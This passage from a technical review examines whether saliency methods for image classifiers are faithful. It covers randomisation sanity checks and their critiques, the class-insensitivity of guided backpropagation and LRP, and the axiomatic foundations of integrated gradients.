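Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of IG's inventors, had already objected to an earlier workshop version of the study in *A Note About*. They traced the apparent insensitivity on MNIST to the analysis taking absolute values and including the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, IG assigns zero to all of these pixels whatever the weights are, so any two IG maps of the same digit agree on most of the image.

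Those shared zeros greatly raise the rank correlation. Two lists with zeros in the same 80% of places and unrelated positive numbers everywhere else have a rank correlation of about 0.98, which explains why the workshop version found values of nearly 1.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute scores dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and stayed there. Multiplying the digits by random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, so the input factor alone accounts for the remaining similarity. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative, and the sum of the scores approached zero, as completeness requires when the score for the original label collapses.

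The reply shows that IG's attribution values depend on the model's weights, at least on MNIST. It doesn't fix the problem with the unsigned heatmap, which can still show a recognisable digit when the network has learned nothing about digits. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that the visualisations need more work. They also say that they have not shown IG to be trustworthy, only that this evidence doesn't show it to be untrustworthy.

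### Removing the input factor

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, computed IG with and without the factor that multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline. When they randomised an Inception network from the top down, the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomisation step on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the full version. In the label test on MNIST, the full version also kept the input's structure, while the version without the factor kept almost none. Guided backpropagation failed randomisation tests even though it has no such factor.

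They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. Leaving it out permanently has a price, because the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

They also found that infidelity, an error measure that generalises completeness, rose from 2.8 to about 1,234 for the full version of IG after two steps of the test. They think random weights made the function rougher, so the usual number of points estimated the integral badly. Some of the change in an IG map during the test may therefore be numerical error.

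The results were different for text, which the same researchers tested by randomising the weights of BERT, a language model, after training it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The maps from both versions of IG changed so much that their median similarity to the originals was close to zero. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up their scores to get one score per word. The numbers contain no outline that could show through, and positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. The experiment used only ten random runs per layer. It doesn't show that IG is more faithful on text, only that text lacks the visible structure that makes image maps look alike.

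### When the right map looks like the input

A map can also stay the same because the task allows little variation between maps. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in this case are no evidence for or against the saliency method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to test it.

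They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to part of the image that a random network would not be expected to single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in 50% of the MNIST images and trained a network to identify the incomplete digits. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image. They trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had to classify, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network.

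They also paired small ImageNet photographs from two groups of classes, for example an espresso with a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. The network reached about 77% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both photographs for a network with random weights and for one without the extra training.

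These experiments show that guided backpropagation does not always just copy the input. However, the evidence is mainly example maps, and the networks being compared can differ in every layer. A method that responds only to the lower layers could produce the same results, so they are compatible with the erratum. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between the two methods, because both pass once the task is chosen carefully.

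### What random upper layers leave in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP did badly when the researchers randomised the weights of three image classifiers. But the same two methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and IG in a test that blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures the drop in the prediction. Several of the researchers, including Binder, helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the result, but their main arguments are mathematical and can be checked.

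One argument concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore do extremely well. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness. In the conference version, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) add that tuning a saliency method to do well on the test might select for noisier maps.

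They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g(φ(x)) doesn't either, whatever weights g has, so the pixel should get a score near zero both before and after g is randomised. When the researchers randomised VGG-16, an image classifier, above its twelfth layer, a lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball stayed relevant.

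Large activations also tend to remain influential after the weights are randomised. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two groups of neurons of the same size, and every signal in the strong group is at least five times as large as any in the weak group. If the neuron's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, then when the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total will exceed it at most about 6% of the time. The output can therefore change a great deal while the same regions of the image continue to determine it.

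Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The network still did much of what it had done before, so a faithful saliency map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They propose using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank methods that pass it.

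### What a pass or a fail establishes

The noise example shows that a map can change for reasons unrelated to the weights, so it makes sense to run the method twice on the unchanged network first. If the map is stable, passing the test shows that the method depends on the weights in some way, but not that its scores are right. Sarpong and Commey call the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for its intended task.

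If a map fails the test, a person can't use that rendering of it to tell a trained network from one with random layers, which is a good reason not to use it to find faults in those layers. But the map may still highlight the right pixels for the trained network, as it could for an MNIST digit. The failure may also come from the rendering, as it does when someone discards the signs of IG scores.

### Revised versions of the test

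Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. One version, "Smooth", averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then scored worse, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. On VGG-16, the largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains only part of the original differences.

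Their "Efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained, on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered map. This avoids the problems with layer order and SSIM. However, the bins ignore where the scores are in the image, so a map that moved from a dog to the sky with the same set of scores would count as unchanged.

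The researchers ran the test on ten methods, using two ImageNet classifiers and small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the Efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 finding. No method was best on every task. Random scores, which should always come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins.

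Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of each version of the test by checking whether its results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. The original test never scored highest in 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were small. No version scored above 0.74 out of 1. Every saliency method's explanations changed to some degree when the network became random, so every method passed the test when it is treated as yes-or-no, as Binder and colleagues recommend.

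### Recent uses

Researchers have also applied the tests to models other than the original classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in images, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used the Efficient version on classifiers of satellite and aerial images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduced a method that explains why a network represents two inputs as similar or different, and ran the weight test on it from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. The method's maps lost their structure as soon as one layer was randomised, whether the test started from the top or the bottom.

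The order in which layers are randomised affects how such results should be interpreted. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a new method's saliency map of a sea lion lost the animal's overall shape before the fine edges. The paper takes this gradual decline as evidence that the method depends on weights at several depths. But the same decline would be expected from the argument about intact lower layers, because the layers that detect edges keep their trained weights until late in the test.

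Whether a saliency method passes can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 to test SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP. The maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, which would be a clear fail, but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. The paper uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, citing Binder and colleagues' criticism of it.

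*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a sharper disagreement between similarity measures for a medical image classifier with a built-in saliency map. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which suggests the map fails the test, but the overlap between their highest-scoring tenths of the image was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is almost always high for smooth maps with only positive scores. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) rank their two features in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

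*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations themselves. It represents each backward pass as a set of weighted routes from output to input, and measures a distance that is 0 if two networks use identical routes and 1 if they share none. When the researchers randomised ViT-B/16, an image classifier, the distance rose to about the level they found between completely random networks. But an LRP map of the randomised network still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map. The calculation had changed almost entirely, but much of that change disappeared when LRP added up the routes into one score per pixel. The paper accepts that the map itself still fails the test, which matters because most users see only the map.

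## Backward rules that ignore the later layers

If a photograph contains a zebra and an elephant, the saliency map for "zebra" should differ from the map for "elephant". With guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and a widely used LRP rule, the two maps are almost the same. Several researchers have traced the problem to the backward rules, which also helps explain why guided backpropagation did badly in the weight test.

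### How filters add up to the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet partly reconstruct the input. Their proof starts with a small network that has random weights. It slides N filters over the image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results to get the logit for class k:

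fₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ × ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the patch of the image at position j, wᵢ is filter i, and Vᵢⱼ is the weight that class k gives to that filter at that position. For patch j, guided backpropagation returns

Σᵢ ReLU(Vᵢⱼ) × wᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ · yⱼ > 0

The ordinary gradient is the same sum with Vᵢⱼ in place of ReLU(Vᵢⱼ).

A filter is active only if its dot product with the patch is positive. When all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the active filters are spread evenly around the patch's direction. Averaging many of them cancels their components perpendicular to the patch, so the result points in the patch's direction. Guided backpropagation computes such an average, because ReLU(Vᵢⱼ) is never negative. The result has about the same strength for every patch, so faint patches look stronger than they were, but the pattern inside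 each one is preserved. Together the patches form a recognisable copy of the image. Each class has its own weights V, but with enough filters the average is the same for all classes.

About half of the weights V are negative, so the terms in the gradient cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network because it includes the inactive filters, which point away from the patch. With max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, DeconvNet's map resembles the image too. Inactive filters output zero, which is rarely the largest value, so the signal passes mostly through active filters.

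The number of filters needed depends on the patch size. For 3 × 3 colour patches, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. They also tried a random network where every hidden neuron received the whole image. Even with 70,000 such neurons, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The proof doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random. Nie and colleagues argue that the filters in trained networks let through only some patches, such as those with edges, so guided backpropagation recovers the image without much of its background. They think the result is the same for every class because the neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar histograms of weights. This reasoning is weak because two neurons can have the same histogram and still respond to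 entirely different inputs.

Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, although noise may account for part of the difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed. When they gave the fully connected layers random weights, guided backpropagation's map again stayed almost the same. Training does affect its map, but mainly through what the convolutional layers learned.

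### Why the z⁺ rule forgets the class

LRP doesn't discard negative signals at each ReLU, so it needs a different explanation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found one for the z⁺ rule, also called LRP-α1β0, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative. The fraction in brackets is neuron i's share of the positive input to neuron j. All the shares for one layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the saliency map is a product of these matrices:

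R_input = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × R_output

R_output contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for the other classes, so the choice of class enters only at the right-hand end.

Multiplying by a non-negative matrix replaces the product's columns with weighted sums of those columns, with no negative weights. The new columns therefore lie between the old ones, and the angles between them tend to shrink. If all the columns end up pointing in one direction, the product has rank one and sends every starting vector in that direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two columns align. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

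For example, suppose every layer has the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. (Dividing it by 3 would make each column sum to 1, as the z⁺ rule requires, without changing any angle.) Class A starts from (1, 0) and class B from (0, 1), so their maps are the two columns of the product:

| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
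| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

After one layer, class A's map gives two thirds of the relevance to the first feature. After four layers, class A's map gives it 50.6% and class B's map gives it 49.4%. In a deep network, the last layer can do little more than change the size of the whole map or flip its sign, and the usual rescaling removes the change in size. Different photographs still get different maps, because the matrices contain each photograph's activations.

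The theorem of Sixt and colleagues applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have finitely many layers, so how quickly the product of the matrices converges matters. In simulations with random matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, non-negative products converged to a single direction, to within rounding error, after about seven multiplications. Convolutions slow the convergence because each neuron receives signals from only a small area.

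### Measuring the convergence

To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, five for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, and propagated them back towards the input. At each layer on the way, they computed the cosine similarity of the results. If this "cosine similarity convergence" reaches 1, the relevance has the same direction regardless of what came from the later layers.

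Nearly all the modified backpropagation methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient × input in these networks. Another LRP variant, with large weights on both positive and negative contributions, converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. Even in a six-layer network, the z⁺ rule's median similarity was within 0.000001 of 1.

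They found the same pattern when they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, they used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

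Sixt and colleagues think few people had noticed the problem because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A map that highlights the only animal in the picture looks right whether or not it depends on the class.

Negative entries alone don't prevent a matrix product from converging. The columns of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] have a cosine similarity of −0.8, which reaches −0.9997 at the fourth power, so the two maps become nearly identical apart from their sign. This fits the finding that LRP still converges with its common setting α = 2, β = 1, which includes some negative relevance. The columns of [[2, −1], [1, 2]], however, stay at right angles at every power.

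DeepLIFT keeps separate scores for positive and negative contributions but mixes them at every linear layer. The positive score combines positive scores passed back through positive weights with negative scores passed back through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, two separate chains of matrices remained, and the altered DeepLIFT converged as their theory predicts. The network and the images were the same, so this is good evidence that the backward rule causes the problem.

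Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had given a different explanation in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They found that LRP maps were almost identical even for randomly chosen classes, and pointed out that the same ReLUs are active and the same neurons win in max-pooling whichever class the user picks. But the gradient passes through the same ReLUs and pooling layers, and its maps do change with the class. The shared activations and pooling choices can limit which pixels receive any relevance, but they don't make the maps identical.

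### One account for both families

The proof by Nie and colleagues doesn't apply to LRP, and the theory about products of fixed non-negative matrices doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which isn't such a product. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proposed a mechanism common to both kinds of method, the negative filtering rule, in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

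A method follows this rule if it takes the ordinary backward step but sets some terms to zero so that the inner product between the backward signal and the layer's activations increases. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, and the z⁺ rule drops negative weights. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so removing negative terms never lowers the inner product. The signal becomes more like the activations, and Zheng and colleagues argue that this similarity carries over from layer to layer until the map resembles the image.

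They prove the first step for a random network with one hidden layer and many filters. The weights only need to be equally likely to point in any direction, so the result of Nie and colleagues, which uses normally distributed weights, is a special case. They also prove that a signal aligned with a hidden layer's activations leads to better alignment with the image than a random signal does. This second proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, which is roughly true of random networks but less so of trained ones.

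In tests on VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient's backward rule with a filtering rule one layer at a time, starting from the top. The more layers they replaced, the more the map resembled the image, especially when the network was random. Normally distributed weights and weights spread evenly over a ring gave similar alignment, while weights drawn evenly from −1 to 1 did much worse. Zheng and colleagues treat this as evidence against the earlier theory, but Nie and colleagues showed only that normally distributed weights are sufficient, so their result doesn't predict how other distributions should perform.

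One objection to the rank-one theory is that it predicts no change in the map whatever happens to the upper layers, yet the maps can change. They lost much of their content when most of the upper weights were set to zero instead of randomised, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a linear layer. This doesn't refute the theorem, because deleting so many weights can produce the zero columns and right angles that the theorem excludes.

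Zheng and colleagues also tested Binder and colleagues' argument that large activations keep the maps similar after randomisation. They sent signals back from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% that weren't zero. The two maps differed when the signals started near the input, but the difference disappeared when they started in high layers. Large activations therefore can't fully explain the similarity. For the z⁺ rule, the rank-one theory predicts this result, since any signal that passes back through enough layers ends up in the same direction.

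Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the information a network used, not how much each pixel mattered. On this reading, a negative value is part of the information shown, not evidence against the class. This would also explain why these methods do well when researchers blur the highest-scoring regions. Those regions feed many active neurons, so blurring them disrupts the prediction.

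One experiment tested whether guided backpropagation maps contain enough information for a decision by feeding them back into a network trained on small photographs, in place of the original images. The evidence for the chosen class stayed about the same for some images and changed a great deal for others. The network was right more often when the evidence stayed about the same, so the maps can carry useful information about when to trust a prediction.

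But the map shows what the network "used" only in a weak sense. A random network has learned nothing, yet its map also reproduces the image, so the map shows what reached the active neurons, not what favoured one class over another. The maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical, so they can't explain why a network answered "cat" rather than "dog".

### Mixed rules and contrastive maps

LRP's developers knew about the problem before the rank-one proof. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that using the z⁺ rule or its close relatives in every layer gives maps that hardly depend on the class. They recommended a composite that uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, a rule that separates positive and negative contributions in the convolutional layers, and often a rule that spreads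 relevance evenly in the layers near the input.

They tested this on two collections of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They measured the share of positive relevance inside the box, adjusted for box size so that a uniform map scores 1. On the collection whose photographs often show several kinds of object, the z⁺ rule scored 1.49, guided backpropagation 1.94 and the best composite 2.72. On ImageNet the gap was smaller, with 1.61 for the z⁺ rule and 1.90 for the best composite. The measure is valid only if the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background.

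Sarpong and Commey also describe composites as more faithful in experiments than any single rule. Sixt and colleagues found a more limited improvement. In VGG-16, the basic rule preserves class information through three fully connected layers, but convergence starts again in the convolutional layers. Changing the class can brighten or darken whole regions of the map without changing the finer details within them. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer. The backward pass then goes through an averaging layer, which sends the same signal to every position, and the composite still converged across the image.

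A contrastive map is the map for the chosen class minus a map for the other classes. Gu and colleagues built the second map by starting LRP from all the other classes, with the same total relevance, and after subtracting it they set negative differences to zero. In photographs with zebras and elephants, the contrastive map highlighted only the animal of the chosen class, while ordinary LRP highlighted both.

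In the four-layer example, subtracting class B's shares from class A's leaves (0.012, −0.012). After the software sets the negative value to zero and rescales the map, the first feature appears to carry all the evidence, although the difference is only about 1% of the total relevance. Contrastive maps can therefore recover real class information, but the difference they amplify shrinks as the convergence gets stronger. Sixt and colleagues accept that such methods can increase class sensitivity but maintain that the underlying convergence remains.

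Gu and colleagues' ImageNet test also shows that an evaluation can easily miss the problem. They placed a small patch over each image at the point its map scored highest, then measured how far the correct class's activation fell in VGG-16. It fell by 0.371 for LRP and by 0.384 and 0.391 for two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation did best, at 0.448, even though its maps barely depend on the class, because finding the object is enough to do well when a photograph contains only one.

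Some of the similarity between classes may be legitimate, because a pixel that the lower layers ignore should score near zero for every class. Binder and colleagues made the same argument about randomised layers. This would justify shared blank areas, but not identical scores for the cat and dog classes.

Developers have also defended the z⁺ rule by deriving it from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each layer by a linear function around a chosen reference point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) showed that this theory gives the rule little support. If the reference points stay fixed for small changes in a layer's input, the method reduces to a form of gradient × input. If they can vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any saliency map.

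Methods outside modified backpropagation have the same problem. *CASE* (2025) reports nearly identical maps for different classes from many activation-based methods, the family that includes Grad-CAM, and proposes a contrastive correction for them. For LRP, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared maps for VGG-16's top two classes on 50 photographs. Every rule it tested except the basic one ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. A photograph's top two classes may well be similar animals, so a faithful method could also give similar maps. But the basic rule gave more distinct rankings on the same network, which again suggests that the similarity comes from the backward rules.

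## The path in integrated gradients

IG uses ordinary gradients, so it avoids the faults of the modified backward rules. But it requires a path from the baseline to the input, and different paths between the same two points can give different scores.

### Where completeness comes from

Let γ be a path through the space of inputs that starts at the baseline, γ(0) = x′, and ends at the input, γ(1) = x. Along the path, the output f(γ(α)) depends only on α, and the chain rule gives its slope:

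d f(γ(α))/dα = Σᵢ ∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ(α)/dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of this slope from 0 to 1 is the total change in the output:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ [∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ(α)/dα] dα

Each term of the sum belongs to one feature, and using it as that feature's attribution gives completeness, since the terms add up to the change in the output. On a straight line, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and moving this constant outside the integral gives the IG formula. The derivation also works for a curved path. Sundararajan and colleagues call any attribution of this form a path method.

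*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) claimed completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the change in f between the baseline and the input, for any continuous f that has a gradient almost everywhere in the input space. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these conditions are not enough. A standard counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions with a limit on their steepness, which include all ReLU networks, provided that f has a gradient at almost every point of the path itself.

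That last condition can fail, as it does for max(x₁, x₂) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so the whole line lies along the kink. Software still returns attributions, because it usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. They are (0, 1) if a network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, but (1, 0) if it uses the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. With exact ties like this one, even IG can violate implementation invariance in practice.

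### The path decides the scores

The function f = x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both components rise steadily from 0 to 1, so each averages ½ and IG gives (½, ½).

If x₁ moves first, x₂ is still 0 while x₁ goes from 0 to 1, so the slope for x₁ is 0 and x₁ receives nothing. Then x₂ goes from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1 and receives the whole output. The attribution is (0, 1), and moving x₂ first would give (1, 0). In Lerma and Lucas's picture of this, with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score for x₁ is the area under the path and the score for x₂ is the area above it. Any division of the output between the two features can therefore be produced by some path.

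The Shapley value averages over paths that change one feature at a time, with one path for each order of the features. It agrees with IG for x₁x₂ but not for min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always the smaller feature, so IG gives (1, 0). In the Shapley calculation, changing the first feature has no effect and changing the second raises the output to 1, whichever order is used, so the average is (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues used this example and called it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". They objected more firmly on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

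In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give an example that they think favours IG. The function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ has the value 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2). The Shapley value splits this equally between the two features, while IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 because x₁ enters the product 100 times. But setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, which is a decent argument for the equal split.

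### The argument from cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight-line path with a two-step argument, but both steps turned out to have gaps. They claimed first that only path methods satisfy their axioms, and then that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike.

IG with a baseline of zero is equivalent to a cost-sharing method from economics, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1974. Suppose f(x) is the cost of a joint project when the participants demand the amounts x₁ to xₙ. The method scales all the demands up together from zero and charges each participant a price per unit equal to the average marginal cost of their demand along the way. Each participant's total charge equals their IG attribution.

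In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that any such scheme that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom must be a weighted average of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no feature's value reverses direction along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks without a new proof, on the grounds that the two problems are mathematically the same.

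Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that cost functions are smooth and never fall when a demand rises, and that cost shares are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions permits methods that the theorem excludes.

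The product x₁x₂ shows the problem. A path can start at (0, 0), go once anticlockwise around the unit square (right, up, left, down), and then run straight to (1, 1). The loop leaves the output unchanged overall, but x₁ gets −1 from the top edge and x₂ gets +1 from the right edge. The straight line adds ½ to each, for a total of (−½, 1½). This path method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. But no average of monotone paths could produce a negative score here, because inside the square the output never falls when a feature rises.

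Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls on any monotone path from baseline to input. For smooth functions, a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom if and only if it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The proof adds to f a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks.

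They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms, but not necessarily the extra one, is at least an average of path methods.

### The symmetry claim

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. A method preserves symmetry if it gives such features equal scores whenever they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that IG is the only path method with this property.

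Their proof assumes a path that isn't straight and builds a function that exposes it. Take two features that both go from 0 to 1, and plot one against the other. If they don't move together, the path leaves the diagonal at some point (a, a) and rejoins it at a later point (b, b). Now let f = g(xᵢ) × g(xⱼ), where g(x) is 0 below a, x − a between a and b, and b − a above b. Before the path reaches (a, a) the output is 0, and after (b, b) it is constant, so only the stretch in between earns either feature anything. On that stretch f behaves like the product x₁x₂, and the two scores are the areas below and above the path inside a small square. The path stays on one side of the diagonal, so the areas differ, and two symmetric features get unequal scores. (This version of f follows Lerma and Lucas, because the 2017 definition gives two conflicting values in one region.)

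The proof is sound, but it covers only features that share both their starting and their final value. If the input is (1, 3), the symmetry condition doesn't apply and the path can bend. Lerma and Lucas give a path that bends by an amount that depends on how much the two features differ, so it is straight whenever symmetry requires it and curved otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler path for features between 0 and 1. By time α, feature i has covered a fraction α^(dᵢ²) of its total distance dᵢ. For the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), this path gives attributions of (0.4, 0.1), while IG gives (0.25, 0.25).

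Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry condition, which requires that swapping two symmetric features in both the input and the baseline swaps their scores, but they still found a second path method that qualified.

Lerma and Lucas consider their own curved path artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, which is the simplest path that works. Simplicity is a sensible reason to use IG, but a much weaker one than uniqueness.

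### The theorems that hold now

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored uniqueness by adding other axioms. One is affine scale invariance, which requires the attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change in the model, the input and the baseline, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A change of units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones, so the path between them must be a shifted and rescaled version of the path from all zeros to all ones. On that path, every feature has the same start and end, so symmetry requires a straight line, which stays straight when shifted and rescaled.

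Two further axioms come from economics:

- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score must be proportional to its value.
- Symmetric monotonicity: if f is never steeper in feature i than another function g is in feature j, then f's score for i, per unit of change in i, must not exceed g's score for j per unit of change in j. Features that haven't changed get zero.

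In the table, an attribution method is any rule that depends only on the function, the input and the baseline, so implementation invariance holds by definition.

| Starting from | Required properties | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| All attribution methods | completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | averages of monotone path methods |
| Methods with a single monotone path | symmetry, affine scale invariance | IG |
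| All attribution methods | completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | IG |
| All attribution methods | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity, non-decreasing positivity | IG |
| All attribution methods, for functions that equal their Taylor series | products of powers split by exponent, as in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂; scores for Taylor approximations approach those for f | IG |

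The first four rows cover ReLU networks too, with the same exception for paths along kinks.

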